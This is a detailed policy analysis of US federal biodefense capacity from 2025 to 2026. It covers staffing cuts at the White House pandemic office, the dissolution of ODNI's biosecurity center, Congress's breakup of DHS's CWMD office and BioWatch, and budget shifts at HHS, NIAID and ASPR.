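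The administration argued for a smaller NSC overall, and Rubio called the cuts "right-sizing." Officials told Axios that layers of committees slowed decisions, and that other presidents might have needed them because their cabinet secretaries fought one another, while Trump's got along. As an example, they said that Trump announced he wanted sanctions on Syria lifted, and the secretaries told their deputies to do it. Robert O'Brien, Trump's last national security adviser in his first term, had argued for a policy staff of 60, the number Dwight Eisenhower employed, according to NPR's *Trump shrinks National Security Council in major foreign policy shakeup*.

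The Syria example works because the president had already made a decision. Early in an outbreak, he usually has none to give. Officials first have to work out how the disease is spreading and decide which farms or hospitals to test, and the Agriculture Department and the CDC can disagree about that even if the agriculture and health secretaries are good friends.

### Were there 30 people?

The White House had "a team of as many as 30 people" focused on biological security by the end of Biden's term, according to an August 2026 Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. This is the most widely quoted figure for what the White House lost. The Post attributed it to three former officials who had worked on the issue, two under both Biden and Trump and one only under Biden. They spoke anonymously because they feared professional retaliation. The Atlantic Council repeated the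 figure in a commentary on the Post's article, which is not separate confirmation.

The Post did not say which offices the 30 people worked in, but OPPR alone was too small to account for them. They probably included staff from OPPR, the NSC directorate and the biological specialists at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which was writing rules on pathogen research and DNA orders. If OPPR had 18 people in January 2025, as Time reported, the other two offices would have had about 12. NOTUS's peak of 15 for OPPR would leave 15 for the others, and Think Global Health's figure of more than 20 would leave fewer than 10.

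None of these published accounts gives the size of the NSC directorate under Biden. A dozen or so people across the directorate and OSTP is plausible, since Curlee wrote that the NSC's whole Middle East staff had only ten officers before the 2025 cuts.

Thirty people is a reasonable upper limit, but an imprecise one. They probably worked in at least two offices, perhaps three, though the word "team" implies a single unit. Some of them probably spent their time on drug supplies or bird flu vaccines, which are biosecurity only in the broad sense.

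### The people who filled in

The Post also reported, citing three former officials, that at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity. The article did not date these gaps, but Cameron, Finer and Psaki wrote in August 2025 that nobody in the White House had worked solely on biological threats since July. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) records that participants at a March 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal weapons laboratory, discussed the standing down of the central White House function for coordinating biosecurity. Nix found in June 2026 that there was still no designated team.

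"Solely" is an important word here. An official who spent two days a week on pathogens and three on something else would not count, and the White House did have people who worked on biosecurity for part of their time or for short periods. Three of the former officials described a small, changing group to the Post:

- a junior fellow who did not have a security clearance
- a part-time worker from the research organization Rand
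- two CIA employees with little expertise in the field
- a doctor from the Air Force who had earlier advised the White House's medical office

Much of what the government knows about foreign biological weapons programs is secret, so without a clearance the fellow could not have read that intelligence or attended meetings where officials discussed it. The Rand worker may be the part-timer STAT reported on in July 2025, but neither article gave a name.

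Turnover was itself a problem. Rules that bind many agencies take months to negotiate, and each new staff member has to learn what their predecessor agreed with the departments. A former official told NOTUS that the administration had not finished its policies on risky research because the people working on them at the NSC and OSTP "keep turning over." Curlee estimated that NSC staff need 12 to 18 months to learn how the agencies they deal with really work. Parker was there for about six months, and some of the people who filled in worked only part-time.

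When the Post asked about the staffing changes, a White House official did not address them. The official said the administration's commitment to dealing with biological risks was "clear and ongoing," and criticized a Biden-era biosecurity policy as inadequate despite the staff who had worked on it. The official did not explain why a much smaller and less experienced staff would write a better policy, though a large staff does not guarantee a good one.

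### Whether one office is better than two

There are good reasons to bring the White House's biological work together in the NSC. Under Biden, Panjabi's division between foreign and domestic threats was workable because the two offices cooperated closely. But a virus can cross a border before officials decide which office should lead, and in the first days of an outbreak they may not know whether it is natural or an attack. With a single team, the president has one person to call and the departments know whose meetings to attend. Panjabi preferred a single NSC team, largely because he thought the NSC was better at getting policy made.

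The Atlantic Council noted that presidents have organized this work in different ways since at least the 1918 influenza pandemic, and it too saw a drawback in separate offices. A working group report carried by The Republic of Agora (2026) had reached a similar conclusion before the Post's article appeared. It proposed a White House Office of Biopreparedness inside the NSC with the authority to integrate federal biodefense budgets, an authority OPPR never had.

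Panjabi made his argument in early 2025, when Parker had just started and still had some staff. Parker, whom Panjabi had been glad to see in charge, was gone by the end of July. The advantages Panjabi described require someone to chair the meetings and use the NSC's secure computers.

Consolidation cannot explain most of the staff losses. Merging two offices might make a few jobs unnecessary, such as a second deputy or scheduler. If OPPR and the NSC directorate had about 25 people between them, a merged office could perhaps have managed with 15 or 20. Within six months of the inauguration, they had one part-time employee. The Atlantic Council, which defended the merger, said the staff cuts had left too few officials for the work and did "not serve President Donald Trump well." It asked for more biodefense staff at the NSC.

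It also wanted Trump to put the national security adviser in charge of biodefense, much as Biden's 2021 order had done until Trump revoked it. In *How Donald Trump Can Fix US Biodefense*, published in The National Interest, O'Brien gave a more favorable account of Trump's first day back in office, citing the president's instruction to the NSC to fortify biosecurity as evidence that he took the risk seriously. Trump did give that instruction, but it let the adviser decide what units to create, and the unit Waltz's NSC set up was defunct by August.

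In July 2026 the White House told NOTUS that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were handling pandemic preparedness together. A year earlier it had said that the Homeland Security Council was responsible for this work. Sharing it may make sense, since an outbreak can affect foreign policy, border control and hospitals at once, but doing so gives up the main advantage of consolidation. The NSC contributed one specialist that month, Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist from the CDC who returned as director of bioresponse.

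## Intelligence and homeland security offices for biological threats

White House staff relied on other parts of the government to learn what foreign weapons laboratories were doing and to detect an attack inside the United States. Two offices that specialized in this work were broken up in 2025 and 2026. One was the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center (NCBC), part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Trump's director of national intelligence announced NCBC's breakup. The other, the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD) in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), remained in place until Congress agreed to the administration's request to divide it among other parts of the department.

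### What NCBC did

The center opened in 2005 as the National Counterproliferation Center, after a commission on weapons of mass destruction recommended it. Its task was to help stop the spread of nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that could carry them. It gained "biosecurity" in its name during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to ODNI's *National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center*, the center led the coordination of all intelligence work on biosecurity and foreign biological threats.

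If one agency learned that a foreign laboratory was buying unusual equipment, and another had a source who knew the laboratory's director, each might consider its own information minor. A coordinating center could put the two together and ask both agencies to find out more. This work requires people who know how the different agencies operate, and most of NCBC's staff were detailees from elsewhere in the government.

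### The "ODNI 2.0" plan

On August 20, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced a reorganization of her office called "ODNI 2.0." ODNI (2025) said the plan would shrink the office by more than 40 percent by the end of September and save over $700 million a year. Gabbard called the office "bloated and inefficient" and accused the intelligence agencies of leaking secrets and using intelligence for political ends.

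NCBC's core functions would move to ODNI's Mission Integration directorate and National Intelligence Council, whose analysts write assessments that draw on the work of all the agencies. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* described the change to the center as "refocusing" and "descoping", while NOTUS's *Tulsi Gabbard Says She's Cutting Nearly Half of Her Office's Staff* reported that the center would be dissolved.

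ODNI argued that the center was redundant because the National Intelligence Council already monitored intelligence on the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It also argued that the center had taken on biosecurity in a national emergency, and that "taking action to address global health issues" was far outside ODNI's core mission.

The argument that NCBC was redundant has some merit. A council that already follows weapons programs could absorb a few biological specialists, and Mission Integration is a sensible place to coordinate agencies. But besides monitoring threats, NCBC got agencies to fill gaps in what analysts knew, such as missing information about a foreign laboratory. That work could go unassigned even if analysts kept writing excellent assessments.

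The argument about global health is weaker. It may apply to natural outbreaks abroad, which other agencies also track, but it does not apply to foreign biological weapons, which had been part of the center's work for 15 years before the pandemic.

### How many people left

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence as a whole had about 2,000 employees in February 2025 and 1,500 by mid-August, with a target of about 1,300, according to a senior official quoted in CBS News' *Gabbard cutting Director of National Intelligence staff by roughly 40%*. NOTUS reported nearly 1,850 employees.

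None of these figures quite matches the percentages ODNI announced. A cut from 2,000 to 1,300 is 35 percent, and a cut from 1,850 to 1,300 is 30 percent. ODNI promised a cut of over 40 percent in its news release and nearly 50 percent in its fact sheet. It did not explain the difference, but it may have counted contractors or vacant posts in some of its totals.

ODNI did not publish how many posts NCBC lost. It estimated that reducing the center would save about $29 million a year, a large cut compared with those to the centers on foreign influence ($7 million) and cyber threats ($10 million). We cannot convert the $29 million into a number of people, because home agencies often pay the salaries of staff on loan and some of the savings could have come from contracts.

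*Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*, an ABC News report carried by 6abc, said that posts marked for closure would end on September 23, that ODNI would leave vacancies unfilled, and that staff on loan would return to their home offices. Since most of NCBC's staff were on loan, many of them probably went back to other agencies instead of losing their jobs. The government would then have kept their knowledge of biological weapons, but they would no longer have worked on the subject together at one center.

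ODNI shrank again in the summer of 2026 under its acting director, William Pulte. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that ODNI had fired some staff and ordered a larger number of officers back to their home agencies. Neither Pulte nor the White House gave details, so it is unclear whether these cuts affected staff doing the biological work that ODNI had kept in 2025.

### Congress and the smaller ODNI

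Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, praised Gabbard's plan as a return to the lean organization Congress had intended. He had proposed capping ODNI at 650 full-time employees, half of Gabbard's target. Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed that ODNI needed "thoughtful reform" but had no confidence in Gabbard to carry it out. He objected to what he saw as her record of politicizing intelligence, not to the loss of a biosecurity center in particular.

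In July 2025, a month before Gabbard announced NCBC's breakup, a Senate Intelligence Committee bill had a section called "Transfer of National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center" (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2025). The law passed that December has a section headed only with the center's name, and another that calls for a plan for ODNI's staffing (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2025).

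### What CWMD did

Congress created CWMD in 2018, during Trump's first term, to bring together the department's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Callahan (2024), then the office's assistant secretary, told a House subcommittee in *Securing our Nation from WMDs* that the Biden administration was requesting $418 million for fiscal 2025 to support 259 federal employees and the office's programs. Contractors added considerably to the workforce, and her online staff meetings drew an average of 450 people.

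Much of the office's work concerned radiation. It bought detectors for border officers, the Coast Guard and the Secret Service, and its Securing the Cities program trained and equipped local police to look for nuclear material. A large part of its other work concerned biological threats.

The National Biosurveillance Integration Center, a unit of CWMD, combined reports about disease in people, farm animals, wildlife and the environment. If a few people in a county had an unusual fever and animals nearby were dying, the center could recognize a connection sooner than a county health department that might see only the human cases. CWMD's intelligence staff separately wrote reports on threats to health, food and agriculture, and their readers included the Food and Drug Administration and the State Department.

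By 2024 the office was also studying artificial intelligence. In his executive order on AI, Biden had told the secretary of homeland security to evaluate whether people could misuse AI to develop or produce weapons of mass destruction, and CWMD supported that work. Callahan told the subcommittee that AI would probably make attacks with such weapons easier to plan and carry out, for experts and beginners alike. She also saw benefits, and said the office was already using AI for cargo screening and disease surveillance. The office the administration was dismantling had studied the same danger that worried administration officials in August 2026.

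### BioWatch

CWMD's best-known biological program was BioWatch, a network of air samplers in more than 30 metropolitan areas that together hold over a third of the country's population. It is meant to detect an airborne attack before people fall ill, because some diseases are much easier to treat before symptoms appear.

The samplers draw air through filters, which workers collect and take to a laboratory. Technicians there use polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of genetic material until there is enough to detect. If they find material from an agent on the program's list, local and federal officials have to decide whether it came from an attack and what to tell the public.

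Callahan described the technology as "proven" and "reliable," and PCR is a standard laboratory method, but the system has other limits. BioWatch tests for certain agents, so it could miss one that isn't on its list. Collecting and testing the filters takes time, and people may have been breathing the agent for many hours before anyone knows. The network also leaves out most of the population and cannot detect an attack through food or water.

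Callahan indirectly acknowledged some of this in her testimony. She said that CWMD was trying to detect a broader range of agents and shorten the time before people received treatment, following a review that included state and local officials. The problem remained unsolved after the office's breakup. In September 2026, *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say* (Graham, 2026) reported that new technologies were forcing the department to rethink how it detects biological agents.

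BioWatch staff also gave more than 300 training sessions a year and helped run over 100 local exercises and drills. This preparation could help in a natural outbreak or a chemical accident, even if the samplers never detected anything.

### The authorization that lapsed

CWMD's legal authorization lapsed in 2023, before Trump returned to office. The House passed a bill to extend it, but Congress had not enacted an extension when Callahan testified in March 2024. The office continued to operate because Congress kept funding it.

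Between October 2023 and February 2024, the office lost 24 federal employees, about a tenth of the total. Twelve left in December, more than three times the usual monthly number. Callahan said that those who left during this period had more than 300 years of combined experience, and that uncertainty about the office's future had a "devastating effect" on morale.

In April 2025, reports appeared that the administration might close the Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD). In May, the administration made CWMD's assistant secretary also the acting head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Former leaders of both agencies criticized the arrangement for drawing attention away from the threat of terrorists using weapons of mass destruction.

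### What the administration requested and Congress enacted

In the budget request it sent to Congress in May 2025, the administration proposed to dismantle CWMD, move its functions and resources elsewhere in DHS, and end all four of the office's own appropriations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026).

The Trump administration needed help from Congress to reorganize the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD) at the Department of Homeland Security. Since fiscal 2007, the department's annual spending laws have barred the secretary from using the money to reorganize the department under a general power in the Homeland Security Act, unless Congress explicitly approves. In fiscal 2022, Congress made an exception that let the Biden administration move certain functions out of CWMD. The Trump administration asked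 for a much wider exception that covered the whole office.

The House Appropriations Committee accepted both the exception and the end of the separate funding. The House passed a negotiated version in January 2026 and took up the Senate's amended version on April 30. That bill became Public Law 119-86.

Section 513 of the bill, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), keeps the general ban on reorganizations but exempts moving CWMD's functions "to other offices and organizational units within the Department." The moves must be consistent with a table in the explanatory statement that accompanied the bill. The section also lets the secretary transfer money that earlier laws had given to CWMD. The part of the law that used to fund the office no longer contains an appropriation for it.

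Section 513 is worded as a permission, but the secretary had little practical choice because Congress had funded these functions in other parts of DHS. The breakup was the administration's idea. Congress made it law but did not repeal the older statute that created CWMD. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, pointed out that the U.S. Code still described an office led by an assistant secretary, and argued that Congress needed to rewrite that provision.

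### Where CWMD's work went

The explanatory statement, Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, assigns about $375 million of CWMD's work to other parts of the department:

| New home | Main functions | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| FEMA | Biological support for states and cities, training and exercises, Securing the Cities, operational support | $216.7 million |
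| Secretary's office | Risk assessment and planning for detection ($33.2 million), National Biosurveillance Integration Center ($24.0 million) | $57.2 million |
| Science and Technology Directorate | Research on detection and forensics | $54.4 million |
| Customs and Border Protection | Radiation detectors at ports of entry | $42.1 million |
| Transportation Security Administration, Coast Guard, Secret Service | Portable and handheld detectors | $4.6 million |

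The largest item is $83.7 million for a "Biological Support Program" at FEMA. This is very likely BioWatch, although that name does not appear in the statement's list of transfers. The program and the biosurveillance center together make up nearly 29 percent of the total. The intelligence staff and the work on AI are not listed separately, and may have moved as part of larger items such as risk assessment.

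The total is about 10 percent less than the $418 million that Biden requested for fiscal 2025. Most of CWMD's programs therefore survived, at least on paper, and the change saved much less than closing them would have. By contrast, nearly all of the White House pandemic office's work depended on a small staff who left.

FEMA now appears to run the air samplers, while the Science and Technology Directorate researches better ones and the secretary's office analyzes disease reports. One assistant secretary used to be responsible for all three. A drawback of the split is that researchers who develop a faster sampler have to persuade another agency to buy and use it.

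Congress anticipated this problem. The statement told the secretary to appoint a department-wide coordinator from the senior civil service and required a briefing within 90 days on plans to ensure "no degradation" of the work CWMD had done. Coyle thought the coordinator would have much less influence than an assistant secretary had. That seems likely, since the coordinator would have to get agencies such as FEMA and Customs and Border Protection to cooperate without controlling their budgets.

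Coyle still thought some of the moves made sense. Customs officers already used the radiation detectors at the border, and FEMA already ran much of the department's training. By mid-May 2026, the former manager of CWMD's training program had reported that her group was at FEMA. No published count shows how many of the office's employees moved with their programs and how many left.

### The case for keeping CWMD together

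The explanatory statement orders the transfers but gives no reason for them. The best argument for breaking up the office is probably that the people who use equipment every day, such as customs officers with radiation detectors, should be responsible for buying and maintaining it. CWMD also had a record of management problems, including frequent changes of leadership, low morale and staff turnover, which GAO reported in 2022.

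Callahan accepted that the office had started badly. She told Congress that morale and feedback from its partners had begun to improve after GAO's report, but that uncertainty about the office's future then reversed many of the gains. The wave of departures in December 2023 supports her explanation for the later losses, though that uncertainty cannot explain the problems GAO had found a year earlier.

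After leaving the government, Callahan defended the office in *The US can't afford to dismantle DHS's Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, published in The Hill. She wrote that local officials in Seattle had told her the committees overseeing BioWatch were the only place where the city's public health and public safety leaders met regularly. She also wrote that this group was the first to detect COVID-19 in the United States, even though BioWatch was not designed to find it.

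Callahan's account is not an independent assessment, because she had led the office and was repeating what its local partners had told her. If her account is right, it is good evidence for bringing local officials together before an emergency, but it is little help in judging the air samplers, which did not make the discovery. The same meetings could continue under FEMA if FEMA pays for them and sends people who know the subject.

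Her prediction about money was more accurate. CWMD used less than 1 percent of the department's budget, and the transfers saved little, as she had expected. She also warned that closing the office would leave cities hosting the 2026 World Cup scrambling for equipment and expertise. Congress approved the breakup about six weeks before the tournament began, an awkward time to move the staff who trained local police and firefighters, even if the programs continued.

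Democrats later described the breakup as part of a wider retreat from counterterrorism. *Failure to Protect*, a July 2026 report by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee under Senator Gary Peters, states that the administration "dissolved" CWMD. It cites a June 2025 article about the budget request, when the administration had only proposed dissolving the office. The report does not mention that Congress then approved the plan in a spending law that the report elsewhere calls bipartisan.

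The FBI, which investigates biological attacks as crimes, folded its Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate into its Counterterrorism Division, according to a trade publication cited in the report. The FBI's April 2026 organization chart no longer shows the directorate as a separate unit. Its agents may well be doing the same work in the larger division, but the FBI and DHS both gave up their separate offices for these weapons within about a year.

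## Health and foreign aid agencies, and total biodefense spending

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has a far larger biodefense budget than the White House or the Homeland Security office that Congress agreed to break up. In 2025 HHS sent layoff notices to some of its outbreak and biodefense staff, and the administration asked Congress to spend much less on health research and preparedness. Congress rejected the deepest research cuts. By August 2026 the main biodefense budgets at HHS were close to their 2024 levels, but the department had lost many experienced people, and its main infectious disease institute was moving away from biodefense.

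### The health department's preparedness arm

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) manages the Strategic National Stockpile of emergency medical supplies and pays companies to develop and produce medical countermeasures. According to the Alliance for Biosecurity's *FY 2026 Appropriations Requests* (2025), companies need consistent federal money to keep making these products. The alliance is an industry group with an interest in this funding, but anthrax drugs do have almost no buyers in an ordinary year.

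On March 27, 2025, HHS announced a restructuring that would move ASPR into the CDC (Michigan Public, 2025). HHS expected the whole restructuring to save $1.8 billion a year and cut 20,000 full-time positions, according to Leader's Edge (2025), an insurance trade magazine. The enlarged CDC would concentrate on infectious diseases, and programs on subjects such as maternal health would close or move elsewhere (Grantmakers In Health, 2025).

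The plan had some logic, because the CDC detects outbreaks, ASPR supplies the medicines, and a merger would put both under the same boss. But ASPR also works on hurricanes and other disasters that have nothing to do with infection. Two of its former employees and a former senior HHS official told NOTUS that the reorganization could seriously hamper its work. NOTUS's *A Little-Known Agency With a Big Role in Disaster Response* described the move as a demotion and quoted one former official's prediction that the country would "get left in the dust" on disaster preparation.

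The merger had apparently not gone through by the summer of 2026. ASPR was still publishing plans in its own name in July, and the administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 included separate funding for it.

In October 2025, during a government shutdown, HHS sent layoff notices to employees at several agencies, including ASPR. A former HHS official told The Washington Post, whose report appears in Powers Health's *700 CDC Layoffs Reversed Amid Backlash Over Cuts to Disease Response Teams* (2025), that the ASPR employees included people with top-secret clearances who worked with the intelligence agencies on pandemics and weaponized pathogens. Others helped coordinate biodefense drills, and a third group watched for outbreaks, natural disasters and cyberattacks on hospitals for the department's main operations center.

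The notices to the health department's cleared staff were more serious because the intelligence agencies were also losing specialists who interpreted secret reports about biological weapons. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had set September 23 as the end date for the posts it was closing, including those at its biosecurity center, so the two cuts fell within about three weeks of each other.

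HHS spokesman Andrew Nixon said that everyone who received a notice had been designated "non-essential" by their own division. If he meant the designations that agencies use in a shutdown, those are a poor test of whether the government needs a job in the long run. An official planning a spring biodefense drill can stay home for a few weeks in October, but someone still has to plan the drill. Nixon would not answer questions about individual offices, so the number of notices at ASPR is unknown. It is also unclear how many of these employees eventually left, since HHS quickly withdrew hundreds of notices at the CDC.

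### The CDC's outbreak staff

Many of the CDC's outbreak investigators had a turbulent year, even though the administration said it wanted the agency to concentrate on infectious diseases.

Layoffs across HHS began at the start of April 2025. According to PBS's *Layoffs begin at HHS agencies*, the government seemed to want "a much smaller, infectious disease agency." That spring, the administration proposed a budget that would keep more than $4 billion for the CDC and focus it on disease surveillance, outbreak investigations and preparedness. The request would also have ended the agency's Public Health Preparedness and Response program, on the grounds that states could do this work "more effectively." The Pandora Report (2025), a biodefense newsletter, quoted the request and called it "incredibly short-sighted."

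The administration's reasoning has some basis, since states handle much of the work in a local outbreak. It is less convincing for biological attacks. Any state could be attacked but most never will be, so few legislatures will spend much on preparing. An outbreak that starts in a badly prepared state can also spread to its neighbors. These are the usual reasons for funding such preparations nationally.

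The CDC then lost several of its leaders. On August 27, 2025, the White House dismissed the director, Susan Monarez, who had taken office less than a month earlier. Her lawyers said she had refused to approve "unscientific, reckless directives" and fire health experts. They also argued that only Trump himself could remove her. At least four senior officials announced their resignations soon afterwards, according to Scientific American's *CDC's Leadership Is in Chaos* (2025):

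- Daniel Jernigan, an influenza specialist who directed the center for emerging diseases and those that pass from animals to people
- Demetre Daskalakis, who directed the center for immunization and respiratory diseases
- Jennifer Layden, who ran the office for public health data and surveillance
- Debra Houry, the chief medical officer

All four resigned, so a list of layoffs would omit them. Their departures were still a large loss for biosecurity, because three of them ran the parts of the CDC that would probably detect an unusual respiratory disease first and have to explain it.

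Jennifer Nuzzo of Brown University overstated the problem when she told Scientific American that "no one is home to watch out for health threats to the nation." In the same interview, Georges Benjamin, who led the American Public Health Association, pointed out that the CDC was still protecting people around the clock and working on numerous outbreaks. He worried more about confusion over who had the authority to make decisions, which he said was causing delays. Local health officials had told Nuzzo they were not getting information about COVID-19 from the CDC, which is some evidence for a narrower version of her claim.

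The October layoffs caused further confusion when HHS reversed notices sent to about 700 CDC employees. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025), employees learned they had received the notices by mistake. Powers Health reported that the reversal came amid a backlash over cuts to disease response teams. Both accounts could be right, since the backlash may have prompted someone to check the list. Current and former staff described the episode as demoralizing.

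### NIAID and the word "biodefense"

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) funds most of the research on dangerous pathogens at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About a third of NIAID's $6.6 billion budget pays for work on such pathogens, emerging diseases, and radiation and chemical threats, according to *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research center at the University of Minnesota. That is about $2.2 billion a year, several times what Homeland Security spent on its whole office for weapons of mass destruction.

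In early 2026, NIAID staff received emailed instructions to remove "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from the institute's web pages. *Nature* obtained the emails, but did not name the sender, and spoke to four employees who asked for anonymity. *Scientific American* republished the investigation as "Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness.'"

Deleting words from a website does not cancel grants, and researchers could continue the same work under another name. But the employees expected NIAID to give lower priority to both subjects, and to HIV, in a wider reorganization. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, and colleagues had already described the new direction in Nature Medicine on January 16, writing that NIAID would "address the most impactful infectious diseases that Americans currently face" and support basic research in immunology and studies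 of allergic and autoimmune diseases.

The case for this change is that common infections and allergies harm people every year, while a biological attack may never come. Basic immunology can also help in a pandemic, because vaccine developers need to know how the immune system responds to an infection. But companies have little commercial reason to study a rare virus, and scientists cannot do years of research in the first weeks of an outbreak. Nahid Bhadelia, who directs Boston University's Center on Emerging Infectious Diseases, said that ignoring these threats does not remove them and "just makes us less prepared."

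NIAID's Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick, Maryland, which studies dangerous viruses, had already gone into a "safety stand-down" by June 2025. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026) released a follow-up letter to Bhattacharya and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., with further questions about the facility's status and future. According to the letter, NIAID had since restructured the facility under the division that runs its in-house research.

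NIH lost roughly 20 percent of its workforce through layoffs and resignations after Trump's inauguration, CIDRAP reported. There is no separate count of how many of those people worked on biodefense. In March 2025, Michigan Public reported that the first NIH layoffs would mainly affect administrative staff in areas such as procurement and finance, so a laboratory might keep its virologists but lose the person who ordered its supplies.

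### NIAID money and the Pentagon

NIH agreed with the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) to help pay for the kind of work that NIAID seemed to be abandoning. The agreement became public in September 2026. It relies on the Economy Act, which lets one federal agency buy services from another. Under NIH's *Interagency Agreement* (2026), NIH would transfer money to the Pentagon office responsible for chemical and biological defense, which would use its own contracts and grants to develop drugs, tests and protective equipment against pandemic influenza, emerging diseases and weapons of mass destruction.

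According to *NIH to use part of its budget*, an Ars Technica report, the money would come out of NIAID's budget under an agreement that would last ten years and not fix how much NIAID must pay. NIH's leaders had explicitly rejected the sort of projects the money would fund, according to the same report.

Representative Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, accused defense officials of trying to divert billions of dollars without telling Congress. In the committee Democrats' *Defense Officials Attempt to Raid NIH Funds* (2026), she said Congress had provided the money for research on diseases such as malaria, tuberculosis and HIV. The committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cole, replied the next day that "not one dollar" had moved. In the committee's *Cole Corrects Democrat Falsehoods on Interagency Transfers* (2026), he said such arrangements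 between agencies were routine and kept them from duplicating each other's work.

Cole and DeLauro disagreed partly because Cole was describing the transfers so far, while DeLauro was objecting to what the agreement would allow. If large transfers follow, federal biodefense spending could stay the same or even rise, because money from other NIAID research would go to countermeasures, but NIAID would have less to spend on everything else.

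### Biological threats abroad

The United States also tries to stop outbreaks and biological weapons programs before they affect Americans. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) has helped other countries respond to epidemics, and the Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction program helps foreign governments secure or destroy dangerous materials, including pathogens.

In its May 2025 budget request, the administration proposed a new $2.9 billion America First Opportunity Fund in the section on the State Department and USAID. The Office of Management and Budget's *Major Discretionary Funding Changes* described the fund's purpose as "strategic investments that make America safer, stronger, and more prosperous." A fund this broad could perhaps pay for an Ebola response, but the money might just as easily go elsewhere. Congress kept specific amounts for global health in the State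 Department's fiscal 2026 spending, which KFF's *FY 2026 National Security, Department of State and Related Programs (NSRP)* summarizes. These budget figures do not show how many outbreak specialists USAID and the State Department lost, or whether enough remained to run the programs Congress had funded.

The administration also proposed to end the CDC's Global Health Center. HHS did drop a much smaller item, the pandemic influenza money for its Office of Global Affairs. The department listed $7 million for that office in fiscal 2025, but its 2026 plan lists no amount, and the total influenza budget is $7 million smaller.

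In March 2025, Pentagon officials asked the agencies that counter chemical and biological threats to assess cuts to their staff and funding, with options ranging from 25 percent to complete closure. Lawfare reported that this went beyond a normal budget exercise and could prepare the way for Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to eliminate Cooperative Threat Reduction. The request is evidence that officials were seriously considering very large cuts, but it does not show that they had decided to make them.

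### What Congress enacted

The administration's request for fiscal 2026 would have cut NIH's budget by 40.6 percent, from $47.0 billion to $27.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The request would also have closed four of NIH's institutes and centers and combined 19 others into eight, each with 21 to 44 percent less money than its predecessors.

Congress instead gave NIH slightly more than in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* examined five agencies, including the Department of Defense, and found that Congress gave all five more for research and development than the president had requested.

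The next request, for fiscal 2027, was less drastic for NIH overall but still severe for NIAID. The NIH and NIAID figures below come from the American Society for Microbiology's *Federal Science and Public Health Funding Page*. The ASPR figures come from the agency's *FY2026 Operating Plan* (2026) and *FY 2027 President's Budget Request Highlights*.

| Agency | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested |
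|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | $46.8 billion | $47.2 billion | $41.5 billion |
| NIAID (part of NIH) | $6.5 billion | $6.5 billion | $4.75 billion |
| ASPR | $3.63 billion | $3.69 billion | $3.3 billion |

Under the 2027 request, NIAID would lose about 27 percent of its budget, compared with 12 percent for NIH as a whole and about 10 percent for ASPR. NIAID's larger cut fits the shift in priorities that its employees described. The table may slightly understate how tight budgets were in 2026, because an unchanged budget buys less as prices rise.

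Congress increased funding for three preparedness programs in 2026, according to ASPR's plan for that year. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which helps companies turn promising countermeasures into finished products, received $1.05 billion, up $35 million. Project BioShield, a fund for buying countermeasures against weapons of mass destruction, received $850 million, up $25 million. The national stockpile received $1 billion, up $20 million.

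Spending on medical products rose, but money for operations fell by $15 million to about $485 million. The cut equals what ASPR had spent the year before on the HHS Coordination Operations and Response Element, a unit set up to coordinate the use of medical products. The unit got nothing in 2026. The sum is small, and other ASPR staff may have taken over the work.

For 2027 the administration also wanted ASPR's money to remain available indefinitely instead of expiring after two years. ASPR said this would give it more freedom to change contracts and priorities. That could help if a new disease appears halfway through a contract for something else, although Congress would lose some control over when ASPR spends the money.

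### The Council on Strategic Risks' analyses

The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank in Washington, tried to determine what happened to biodefense spending across the government, which the figures for a few agencies cannot show. The Washington Post summarized two of the council's analyses in the August 2026 article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

One analysis of Trump's most recent budget request concluded that the administration was not proposing enough money to match its rhetoric on biosecurity. The other tracked spending across several departments and found that the total peaked in 2024 and declined slightly in Trump's first year, and that the administration was proposing further cuts.

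The Post did not give a dollar figure for either analysis or explain which programs the council had counted. Since 2023, the council has published a "Biodefense Budget Breakdown" to make total federal investment in biodefense easier to see (Regan, 2023, *Introducing CSR's new Biodefense Budget Breakdown*). The second analysis probably builds on that work. As a rough guide to scale, Leader's Edge separately reported that federal bodies with biodefense roles had more than $20 billion a year in 2024, though that estimate may use a broader definition.

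Any such total depends on what the analyst includes. A laboratory that tests for influenza every winter would also test samples after an attack, and one analyst might count all of its budget while another counts none. Reorganizations also make it harder to compare totals from one year to the next. BioWatch, for example, is now probably in FEMA's budget under another name, and an analyst who missed the change would record a cut of more than $80 million that never happened. The council complained that cuts and reorganizations were "clouding budgetary transparency."

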